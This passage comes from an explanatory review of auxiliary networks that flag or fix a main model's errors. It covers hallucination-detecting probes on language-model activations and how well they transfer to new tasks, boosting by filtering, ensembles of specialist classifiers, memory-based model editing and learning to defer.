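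A selection head is more clearly useful in tasks that have no class probabilities to use as confidence scores, such as predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. On this task, at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had a mean squared error of 30.5, compared with 35.5 for a network that estimates its uncertainty from 200 passes with randomly disabled units. SelectiveNet needs only one pass, so it requires much less computation.

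## Error predictors for language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it writes gives the probability of the whole answer. This product is the closest equivalent to a classifier's softmax confidence, but it also depends on wording and length. A model that can correctly name the capital of Australia may still split its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". A ten-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of only about 0.35.

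Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to define for a language model. Its training text covers so many subjects that few questions are clearly outside it, and the model can be wrong about subjects that appear often in that text. The outlier-trained monitor for news summaries described earlier had a narrow task that defined what was familiar. For general-purpose models, researchers mostly train auxiliary networks to predict whether an answer is correct. Many researchers call the wrong answers hallucinations, a term for fluent statements that are false or unsupported by a source text.

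### How to train a probe

The usual auxiliary network is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, follow a typical recipe. They ask the model questions with known answers, and a second language model grades its replies. For each reply i, they record the activations h_i of one layer at the end of the reply and a grade y_i, which is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The probe consists of weights θ and a constant b that minimise:

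(1/N) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i (θ·h_i + b))) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

If θ·h + b is 2, a correct reply adds 0.13 to the sum and a wrong one adds 2.13. The last term keeps the weights small. The language model itself does not change.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler probe. They average the activations for right and wrong answers separately, draw a line through the two averages, and score a new input by its position along that line. The probe already worked well with 160 graded answers, and with 2,560 it matched one trained on 48,540.

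The grades used to train a probe matter more than the probe's complexity. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu et al., 2026) compared three automatic ways to grade short answers. Probes trained on a language model's grades had the highest AUROC. They beat probes trained on grades based on word overlap with the reference answer, which can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. Among probes that read hidden activations, larger ones did little better than smaller ones. Asking the answering model for a one-sentence explanation generally made its errors harder to detect, although its answers were no less accurate.

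### Before and after the answer

A probe can read the model's activations before the model starts its answer or after it finishes. An early probe can save the computation needed to generate a useless answer, but its score depends only on the question. If the model answers the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, an early probe gives both attempts the same score.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an early predictor by giving language models an extra head that estimates, from the question alone, the probability that the model knows the answer. According to Azizian and colleagues, when the head was trained on only one task, it did less well on new tasks but still generalised decently.

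Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small classifier on a model's activations for complete statements, both true and false, about several subjects. The classifier could then judge whether statements about another subject were true. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that adding negations to the statements cut accuracy by roughly 20%. Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained probes on a wide range of question-answering datasets and found that the probes rarely beat confidence scores that need no training when tested on a different dataset.

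Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues revisited early prediction with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested them on five other sets. They compared the probes with a classifier trained on the same grades but given only the text of the question, and with the confidence that the model states when asked. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models.

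| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The question-text classifier did best on TriviaQA but lost most of its advantage elsewhere, so the activations must hold some information about the model's own ability that the question text does not. The averages did not hold on every task. On simple arithmetic, the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence beat the probe, at 0.91 against 0.84, and on GSM8K none of the methods was much better than chance. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well there, so the activations contain a usable signal, but it differs from the one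 the probe learned on trivia.

### Transfer to other tasks

Azizian and colleagues found the same pattern with finished answers. They trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the others. The probes transferred fairly well among sets of general factual questions, but poorly to and from biology questions and maths problems.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested more distant tasks on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its probe reads individual neurons in the model's feed-forward layers and multiplies each neuron's activation by the size of its output weights. Training selects a small number of useful neurons. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models.

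| Training task | Same task | Average of the other five | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.63 (moral judgement) |
| Law | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.70 (science) |
| Financial sentiment | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 (moral judgement) |
| Science | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.72 (law) |
| Moral judgement | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.62 (financial sentiment) |
| Vulnerable code | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.54 (science) |

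Overall, AUROC fell from 0.783 on the training task to 0.563 on other tasks. Some probes ranked answers in reverse. On one model, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 for moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that the same neurons can accompany errors in one task and correct answers in another. But the tasks also differ in format. If a model makes most of its mistakes by answering "yes" too often, a probe could learn to recognise "yes" answers, which would mislead it on a task where "no" is the usual mistake. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 26 answers.

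A probe that loses accuracy on a new task could still be useful if it beat the probability that the language model assigns to its answer, which needs no training. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for over 2,000 probes. It uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects the most doubtful ones. The PRR is 1 for a perfect ordering of the answers, 0 for a random one and negative for one worse than random. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, averaged over three test sets for each answer length.

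| Training data | Short answers: middle-layer probe | Short answers: last-layer probe | Short answers: sequence probability | Long answers: middle-layer probe | Long answers: sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Mix of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
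| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe slightly outperforms sequence probability on the dataset it was trained on, but it loses that lead under every kind of shift. On long answers, it stays ahead of sequence probability throughout, but its PRR on new data is only 0.03 to 0.12. Stacey and colleagues also tested ten other trained methods. On short answers, only one of these, which combines a trained score with sequence probability, beat sequence probability on new data, and it did so in only one setting on one of two models. The choice of layer mattered much less on familiar data than on new data, so a developer who tests only on the training task may choose the wrong layer.

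Probes that use less detailed features may generalize better to new datasets. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven datasets. Raw activations were among the best on the training dataset, but their advantage narrowed on other datasets, where summaries such as the ten highest token probabilities kept more of their accuracy. But when both the dataset and the language model changed, the detector in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026), which uses token-level outputs, did not beat the new model's plain confidence on average.

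### Comparison with sampling several answers

Another untrained method samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy across the groups. If ten answers all mean Canberra, the entropy is 0, and if five mean Canberra and five mean Sydney, it is 0.69. The method takes a lot of compute because the model has to answer each question several times. It also misses errors that the model repeats with confidence. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that these errors are still hard to identify even when token probabilities are added.

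A probe can learn to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, which avoids sampling several, but it then learns to detect disagreement among answers instead of error. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained on correctness grades succeeded. The mismatch between disagreement and error was especially clear on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions that models tend to repeat confidently.

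Comparisons of probes with sampling give sharply different results, even when the task stays the same. Semantic entropy was the best single method on trivia and biomedical questions in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), ahead of two kinds of probe. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the best probe's AUROC was at least 0.367 above the best sampling score for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so sampling scored at most 0.633 each time, and unusually weak sampling may explain much of the gap.

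A probe can also score well because the right and wrong answers in a test differ in style. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks for this with a baseline that uses only the surface text. If a probe's AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's, the probe probably adds little information from inside the model.

### Long outputs and agents

Long answers are harder to grade because one text can contain both true and false claims. When Stacey and colleagues used a language model to grade long outputs, the middle-layer probe's PRR fell from 0.33 on its own dataset to between 0.08 and 0.14 on the others. These scores are low, though better than most of the long-answer results in the table, which used a different automatic grader. Sequence probability was not a useful alternative because its PRR was close to zero.

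Probes can still predict errors to some extent when applied to individual claims. Srey and colleagues trained probes on short benchmark answers and tested them on claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. Results varied, but probes with summarised features could be competitive with sampling and with probes trained on a limited number of labels from the new texts.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a monitor in which a separate language model, the observer, processes a finished text and a probe processes the observer's activations. The monitor was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of texts written from source documents, and tested on another collection, HaluEval. Across four observers, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the weaker dialogue results.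 It does include summaries, but the change of collection alone lowered AUROC on them by 0.10 to 0.17.

A probe attached to one language model can often detect errors in text written by another. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes that checked other models' texts usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on their own model's text. *CHORD* (2026) instead moved the probes themselves between three models of about 8 billion parameters, whose activation lists have the same length, and AUROC fell almost to chance. The same position in the list may carry different information in separately trained models.

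A probe can try to predict failure at several points while an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps, is working. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) tested small models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. On TextCraft, the AUROC for predicting failure was already 0.81 for one model and 0.86 for another after the first round. On WebShop, it rose for one model from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

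These forecasts may partly reflect task difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at task A and 10% of an equal number of attempts at task B. A probe that only recognises the task has an AUROC of 0.90 overall but 0.50 among attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore scores probes within each task, which is a better test for a developer who wants to know when to abandon an attempt and start again.

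### Two explanations for failed transfer

A probe that fails on a new task may have learned cues specific to its training task and missed a signal that both tasks share. More varied training data would help in that case. It is also possible that the tasks share no signal, and then a developer needs graded answers from every task.

Some probes learn the wrong cues. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) had models play characters who hold false beliefs. Several earlier probes appeared to track how likely a reply was, or whether it followed instructions, instead of whether it was true. A new probe trained on examples that separate these properties did much better on the same test.

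How well a probe transfers between related tasks can also depend heavily on its training set. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a probe trained on biomedical questions for the model Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.97 on such questions but only 0.63 and 0.65 on two sets of general questions. A probe trained on trivia scored 0.81 on trivia and 0.87 on the biomedical questions. The two tasks must therefore share some signal, which the biomedical probe mostly missed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

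Azizian and colleagues argue for the second explanation. The weights of probes trained on different tasks usually pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5. A probe trained on six tasks did not work well on the seventh, and no weighted sum of the six separate probes matched a probe trained on the seventh.

The angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because ordinary cosine similarity ignores how much each activation varies. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine similarity of −0.98, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.98, because the second activation barely affects either score. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, corrected for this by weighting the similarity by the variation in the test data. The corrected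 measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

Ying and colleagues propose that models have both shared and task-specific signals. In a 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on one of five kinds of statement (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. They mostly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each.

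Joint training can succeed even when tasks share no signal. Suppose one activation separates right from wrong answers on task A, a second does so on task B, and each is always zero on the other task. A probe that reads only the first activation is useless on task B, but one that adds the two works on both. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this when training on all seven tasks gave about the same results as adding up the seven separate probes. Transfer between the five kinds of statement is better evidence for a shared signal, though those statements were short and mostly machine-written, which makes them more alike than a trivia answer and a maths solution.

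The most direct test of transfer is to train a probe on many tasks and test it on a new one. Azizian and colleagues got poor results with six training tasks. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that achieved robust transfer with more than 40 datasets. Using more datasets may have helped the probe find a shared signal, or made it more likely that one of them resembled the test data.

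A developer who knows the tasks in advance can train a separate probe for each, since a few hundred graded answers are often enough. New tasks are harder. Azizian and colleagues trained 16 small networks with a gate to choose among them, but on a task outside the training data this did no better than one linear probe. They also tried stricter thresholds, meant to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a new task. The strictest method reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 34% to 9% on average, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

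## Specialists trained on the cases a main network gets wrong

To replace wrong answers instead of only flagging them, a developer can train a specialist to do better on inputs that the main network gets wrong. A specialist trained only on pictures that the cat-or-dog network had mislabelled could get them all right by learning to give the opposite of the main network's answer, but it would then be wrong on every picture the main network gets right. Most methods therefore mix the hard cases with easier ones.

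### Boosting by filtering

Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, asked whether an algorithm that does only slightly better than guessing can be made as accurate as one likes. He proved that it can, for tasks with two possible answers. His method, boosting by filtering, works with any kind of prediction rule. With neural networks, the steps are:

1. Train the first network on ordinary examples.
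2. Flip a coin for each example in the second network's training set. On heads, draw new examples until the first network gets one wrong, and keep that one. On tails, draw until it gets one right. The first network is right on half of this set, so copying it would be no better than guessing.
3. Train the third network on examples where the first two disagree.
4. For a new input, use the answer of the first two networks if they agree, and the third network's answer if they don't. This is the same as a majority vote.

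If each network has error rate a on its own training distribution, the vote's error rate is at most 3a² − 2a³, which is 0.028 when a = 0.1.

To see why, let w be the second network's error rate on inputs that the first gets wrong, and r its error rate on inputs that the first gets right. Each group makes up half of the second network's training distribution, so (w + r)/2 = a. The vote is wrong if the first two networks are both wrong, or if they disagree and the third is wrong:

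error = a w + a [a (1 − w) + (1 − a) r]

Substituting r = 2a − w makes w cancel and leaves 3a² − 2a³. Suppose a, w and r are all 0.1. The first two networks are both wrong on 1% of inputs and disagree on 18%. The third is wrong on a tenth of that 18%, which adds 1.8% and brings the total error to 2.8%. Three networks with independent errors would do equally well. Repeating the procedure with a three-network system in place of each network uses nine networks and lowers the bound to 0.23%.

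The condition on a is demanding because the third network must be right on 90% of the inputs on which the other two disagree, and these are likely to be difficult. If it got half of them wrong, the total error rate would be 1% + 9% = 10%, no better than the first network alone.

### Results on handwritten characters

Drucker, Schapire and Simard (1993) first put the method into practice in *Improving Performance in Neural Networks Using a Boosting Algorithm*. They trained networks on 9,709 images of digits, mostly from handwritten postal codes, and tested them on 2,007 others. The last column gives the share of images the system had to reject to reduce the error rate on the rest to 1%.

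| | Error rate | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 4.9% | 11.5% |
| Second network | 5.8% | – |
| Third network | 16.9% | – |
| Majority vote | 4.0% | – |
| Sum of outputs, first two networks | 3.9% | 7.9% |
| Sum of outputs, all three networks | 3.6% | 6.6% |

If all three networks had met Schapire's condition with a = 0.049, the vote's error rate would have been at most 0.7%, but it was 4.0%. Drucker and colleagues note that the later networks usually have higher error rates on their own training data because those data are harder. Adding the networks' outputs worked better than voting because it gives more confident networks more influence.

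On a larger collection of digits, adding the outputs of two networks cut the error rate from 1.4% to 0.8%. Boosting also cut the error rate from 4.0% to 2.4% on capital letters and from 9.8% to 8.1% on lower-case letters.

Some of these gains may come simply from using several networks. *Improving OCR performance using character degradation models and boosting algorithm* compared a boosted group of networks with a group trained independently on similarly distorted characters. When neither group rejected any characters, the boosted group was only slightly more accurate.

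Filtering discards most of the examples it draws. AdaBoost, a later boosting algorithm, reuses one training set and gives more weight to the examples that earlier networks got wrong. In *Training Methods for Adaptive Boosting of Neural Networks*, Schwenk and Bengio (1997) used AdaBoost to reach an error rate of about 1.4% on digits from more than 200 writers.

### Specialists for classes that are easily confused

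A developer can also find groups of classes that the main network confuses and train a specialist for each group. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean did this in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) for a Google image classifier with 15,000 classes and 100 million training images. The main network had taken about six months to train, so it was impractical to train several more like it.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" uses a clustering algorithm to group classes whose probabilities from the main network vary together. For example, "suspension bridge" and "viaduct" go in the same group if they tend to get high probabilities on the same images. This step needs no correct labels. One group contained kinds of bridge, another contained car models, and a third mixed Easter with tea parties and baby showers.

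Each of the 61 specialists had outputs for 300 classes and one "dustbin" class for everything else. Each started with the main network's weights and trained on a mixture of images, half from its own classes and half from the rest. This mixture overrepresents the specialist's own classes. If they make up 2% of ordinary images, their odds against the other classes are 1 to 49, but in training the odds are even. Adding log 49, or about 3.9, to the dustbin's logit corrects for this.

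For a new image, the system takes the main network's most probable class and runs every specialist that covers it. It then looks for the probabilities q over all classes that minimise:

KL(p_main, q) + Σ_m KL(p_m, q)

Here p_m is the output of specialist m, and KL(p, q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k) measures how far q is from p. To compare q with a specialist, the system adds up q's probabilities for all the classes in that specialist's dustbin.

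Suppose the main network gives "suspension bridge" a probability of 0.5, "viaduct" 0.3 and all other classes together 0.2. A bridge specialist gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With one specialist, the best q is the average of the two, which gives "viaduct" 0.50 and "suspension bridge" 0.35. The classes in the dustbin share the remaining 0.15 in the proportions the main network gave them. With several overlapping specialists there is no general formula, so the system has to search for q separately for each image.

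The specialists raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. The gain depended on how many specialists covered the correct class, as these selected rows show.

| Specialists covering the correct class | Test images | Change in correct answers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350,037 | 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 141,993 | +1,421 | +3.4% |
| 2 | 67,161 | +1,572 | +7.4% |
| 3 | 38,801 | +1,124 | +8.8% |
| 5 | 16,474 | +561 | +11.1% |
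| 9 | 4,706 | +208 | +16.6% |
| 10 or more | 9,082 | +324 | +14.1% |

Hinton and colleagues found this trend encouraging because specialists train independently within a few days and a developer can easily add more. But the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from specialisation, because the classes covered by nine specialists differ from those covered by one, and combining more networks often helps even when none is a specialist.

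The main network's first choice also limits which specialists run. If the network labels a viaduct "mushroom", the system does not run the bridge specialists.

### Disagreement between specialists as a warning

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, used specialists to detect adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. They noticed that a network usually misclassifies altered pictures of one class into the same few other classes.

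Each class had two specialists. One learned to distinguish the classes that altered pictures of that class were most often mistaken for, with enough classes included to cover at least 80% of the mistakes. The other learned the remaining classes. With ten classes, this gives 20 specialists, plus a generalist trained on all ten. All 21 networks trained only on unaltered pictures.

The two sets for each class do not overlap and together contain all ten classes, so ten specialists and the generalist are trained on any given class. If all 11 networks trained on a class choose it, the system averages their outputs, and the resulting confidence is usually high. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 networks. Ten of these were not trained on the leading class, so its average probability can hardly exceed 11/21, or 0.52. A threshold of 0.5 therefore rejects most inputs on which the networks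 trained on that class disagree.

The system's confidence was below 0.5 for most of the altered pictures that fooled it, a clearer separation than an ordinary group of five networks gave. However, one specialist that disagrees with the others can also cause the system to reject a normal picture. This had little effect on handwritten digits but lowered the system's confidence on some CIFAR-10 pictures that it classified correctly.

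The altered pictures came from attacks on a different network. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that an attacker who takes the whole system into account can make the generalist and all the relevant specialists agree on a wrong label, which gives that label the highest possible confidence.

### A memory of corrections

Users of a language model can report its mistakes one at a time. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe SERAC, a system that stores each correction as text and leaves the main model unchanged. Two auxiliary networks use the stored corrections. A scope classifier estimates the probability g(z, x) that correction z applies to input x, and a second language model, h, answers inputs to which a correction applies. If z* is the stored correction with the highest probability, then:

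answer = h(z*, x) if g(z*, x) ≥ 0.5, and the main model's answer otherwise

One example in the paper is the correction "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". Its scope includes rewordings of the question. It also includes "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which has a different answer, so a lookup table that returned the stored answer would get that question wrong.

Both auxiliary networks train in advance on sample corrections. The scope classifier learns from inputs inside and outside each correction's scope, while the second model learns to answer the inside ones correctly. Adding a new correction then requires no further training, and the same auxiliary networks can serve different main models.

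Mitchell and colleagues tested the system with ten corrections at a time. On difficult questions, it correctly answered 91.3% of those within a correction's scope and changed the main model's answer on 2.8% of those outside it. The best alternative, a lookup table, answered 51.5% correctly. When they kept the scope classifier but had the main model answer with the correction in its prompt, 27.8% of answers were right, so the second model contributed most of the gain.

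### Errors about a correction's scope

A separate score for each network shows where SERAC fails on these questions.

| Question | Scope classifier is right | Second model would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Within scope, easy | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Within scope, hard | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| Outside scope, easy | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Outside scope, hard | 96.7% | 4.2% |

The second model answers in-scope questions well, so most failures on them come from the classifier. The classifier makes fewer mistakes on out-of-scope questions, but when it passes one to the second model, the answer is almost always wrong. In a fact-checking task, the classifier was right on only 70.6% of the hard out-of-scope claims. Many claims in that task contain numbers, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a classifier that compares summaries of meaning may barely distinguish a sentence reporting 105,000 deaths from one reporting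 111,000.

Later systems have changed how the gate measures relevance. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) stores corrections in an extra layer of the main model. It records which activations are largest for each corrected question and uses the correction for a new question only if enough of the same activations are large. Wang and colleagues tested it with up to 15,000 corrections. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) instead trains a scope classifier for questions about images.

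*SAKE* (2025) changes a language model's activations when a correction applies. In tests, a looser threshold for applying corrections caught more rewordings but also affected more unrelated questions.

The best measure of relevance depends on the questions. Suppose a correction states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. "Where is the Louvre?" has a similar meaning but a different subject, while "Who designed the Eiffel Tower?" has the same subject but asks for a different fact. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) compared several gates on two standard collections, CounterFact and ZsRE. The table gives the share of irrelevant questions that each gate correctly left alone.

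| Gate | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 98% | 0% |
| Same subject and similar relation | – | 91% |
| Small network that compares words | 98.5% | – |
| Similar meaning | 49% | 90% |

Irrelevant questions in the ZsRE dataset often share the correction's subject, so matching subjects fails completely on this dataset. Zhang and Huang also trained extra weights to preserve the original answer when the gate finds no relevant correction. With Llama-3.1-8B on ZsRE, the model preferred the original answer on 88% of irrelevant questions with the full system and 76% with the stored corrections alone.

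Some tests cannot detect scope errors. In the preprint *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) tried every action available to a gate on 1,689 questions from three collections. Ignoring the stored correction was never the only successful action, and a perfect gate did no better than a fixed rule that always used the correction, because the corrected answer was the expected one for every question.

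Singh then deleted the relevant correction for half of the questions. On 52 of the 1,689 questions, only ignoring the remaining corrections then succeeded, and a perfect gate beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. The criticism applies to tests that use only questions about corrected facts. Mitchell and colleagues included irrelevant questions, as did Zhang and Huang, so their results measure whether a gate can reject.

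### Repairing errors without breaking right answers

A network trained to correct another can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *ScopeMem*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both the corrections and the new errors for a model that operates phone apps from screenshots. Their auxiliary network produces 16 lists of numbers that go in front of the main model's input and change its choice of action.

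Ordinary training pushes every choice towards the correct action but does nothing specific to preserve choices that are already right. In ScopeMem, the main model first answers alone. The auxiliary network reads this answer and its confidence, and the main model then answers again with the auxiliary network's output in front of its input. The training loss is:

L = loss on the correct action + k w P

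P measures how much the main model's probabilities have changed, and w is larger when its first answer was more confident. k is 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the penalty applies only to right answers. The developers leave the penalty out for the first half of training, because otherwise the auxiliary network could keep it low by changing nothing.

The table gives results for 1,463 decisions.

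| | Errors repaired | Right answers broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | – | – | 60.1% |
| Earlier design, ordinary training | 196 | 115 | 65.6% |
| Reads the first answer, ordinary training | 243 | 67 | 72.1% |
| Reads the first answer, penalty on all answers | 212 | 47 | 71.4% |
| Reads the first answer, penalty on right answers | 254 | 49 | 74.1% |

The earlier design broke more than one right answer for every two errors it repaired, which its accuracy does not show. A gate based on the main model's confidence would not have solved this. That confidence detected the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.72, but it distinguished ScopeMem's repairs from the right answers it broke with an AUROC of only 0.53. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the auxiliary network to leave right answers alone.

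### Mislabelled examples that look hard

A correct answer to a mislabelled example counts as an error, so collecting a network's errors also collects bad labels. Suppose 1% of 10,000 examples are mislabelled and the main network is wrong on 3% of the rest. It gets about 297 correctly labelled examples wrong and appears to get nearly all of the 100 mislabelled ones wrong, so about a quarter of its apparent errors come from bad labels. In boosting by filtering, these apparent errors make up half of the second network's training set, so about one in eight of its labels would be wrong, compared with one in a hundred in the original data.

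As the main network improves, bad labels make up a larger share of its apparent errors. If it were wrong on only 1% of the correctly labelled examples, about half of its apparent errors would be bad labels. AdaBoost has the same weakness, because it gives more weight to a mislabelled example each time a network predicts a different label.

The postal digits are a weak test of this problem because Drucker and colleagues had a cleaned training set. About 2% of their test images were badly cut out, including fives with the top missing. A specialist can't identify a digit from an image that no longer shows which one it was, so errors on such images may limit what boosting can achieve.

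Hinton and colleagues avoid part of the problem by grouping classes without using labels. Their specialists still train on labels, but they learn from all images of the confusable classes, not only those the main network appears to get wrong.

### Too few hard examples

Specialists, like error predictors, run short of mistakes to learn from when the main network is accurate. Drucker and colleagues give the example of a developer with 9,000 images who uses 3,000 to train a network with a 5% error rate. The second network needs 1,500 of the first one's errors, which would take about 30,000 new images to collect, but the remaining 6,000 images contain only about 300 errors.

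They made up the shortage by slightly shifting, rotating, stretching and thickening the training digits. They needed 153,000 altered images to collect 9,709 for the second network, about half of which the first network had misread. The first network misread fewer than 1% of the unaltered training digits, so most of these roughly 4,850 errors were altered versions of digits it could already read.

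Hinton and colleagues found that specialists for confusable classes overfit easily, because half of their training images come from a small part of the data. To reduce this, they suggest training a specialist on the main network's probabilities for classes outside its group, as well as on the correct labels for its own. They had not yet tested this on specialists, but a speech experiment supports the idea. With 3% of the training data, a network trained on correct labels classified 44.5% of sound frames correctly, while one trained on the probabilities of a fully trained network reached 57.0%. The fully trained network reached 58.9%.

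SERAC needs only one example of each new mistake, because its auxiliary networks have already learned how to apply corrections by training on other ones. To train them, the developer must already have a set of sample corrections, including difficult questions just inside and just outside the scope of those corrections.

### Failures nobody has recorded

Specialists can only learn from mistakes that someone has found, or from patterns of confusion that the main network already shows. In the tests by Hinton and colleagues, 52% of the images belonged to classes that no specialist covered, and the specialists did not change the number of correct answers on those images. SERAC likewise returns the main model's answer when its memory contains no relevant correction, even if that answer is wrong.

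Schapire's guarantee, like that of Geifman and El-Yaniv, does not cover new kinds of input. If the cat-or-dog network and its specialists have trained only on sharp photographs, filtering will find dogs that look like cats but not the mistakes the network would make on blurred photographs. A developer can create blurred examples and filter those for errors, but only after anticipating that blur might occur.

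## Deciding which network answers

A specialist helps only if the gate sends it the right inputs. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are hard. The main network is right on 95% of the easy inputs and 40% of the hard ones. The specialist is right on 60% of the easy inputs and 80% of the hard ones.

| | Easy inputs right | Hard inputs right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network alone | 8,550 | 400 | 8,950 |
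| Gate sends over 70% of hard and 4% of easy inputs | 8,424 | 680 | 9,104 |
| Gate sends over 70% of hard and 10% of easy inputs | 8,235 | 680 | 8,915 |
| Gate sends over all hard and no easy inputs | 8,550 | 800 | 9,350 |

With the less careful gate, the system does worse than it would with no specialist. Sending a hard input to the specialist adds 0.40 right answers on average, and sending an easy one loses 0.35. A gate that sends 700 hard inputs to the specialist therefore breaks even if it also sends 800 easy ones, which is only 8.9% of the easy inputs. In general, about 47% of the inputs sent must be hard for the system to break even, although only 10% of all inputs are hard.

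This calculation assumes that each network's accuracy within a group does not depend on which inputs the gate selects. A real gate may select easy inputs that look hard. Suppose the main network would be right on only 70% of the 900 easy inputs that the less careful gate sends over, and the specialist is still right on 60% of them. The total then rises from 8,915 to 9,140, which makes the gate worth having. A gate can also help less than calculated, if the hard inputs it recognises are mostly ones the main network would have answered correctly.

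### Deferring to the lower expected loss

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, studied a network that can pass a case to another decision-maker, such as a judge or a doctor. They called this learning to defer. The same rule applies when the other party is a specialist network. The system should defer on input x when:

E[other party's loss | x] + c < E[main network's loss | x]

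Here c is the penalty for deferring. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and c is 0.1, the system in the example should defer on a hard input, because the specialist's expected loss plus the penalty (0.2 + 0.1) is less than the main network's expected loss (0.6). It should keep the main network's answer on an easy input, because 0.4 + 0.1 is more than 0.05. The system should not defer just because the main network's answer is doubtful. If a photograph is so dark that the main network's expected loss is 0.50 and the specialist's is 0.45, the system should keep the main network's answer, because 0.45 + 0.1 is more than 0.50.

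Madras and colleagues train the gate and the main network together. If s(x) is the probability of deferring, the loss on each example is:

(1 − s(x)) × main network's loss + s(x) × (other party's loss + c)

This lets the main network concentrate on inputs that the other party handles badly. A monitor that only rejects inputs is the special case where the other party's loss is constant, so the decision depends only on the main network.

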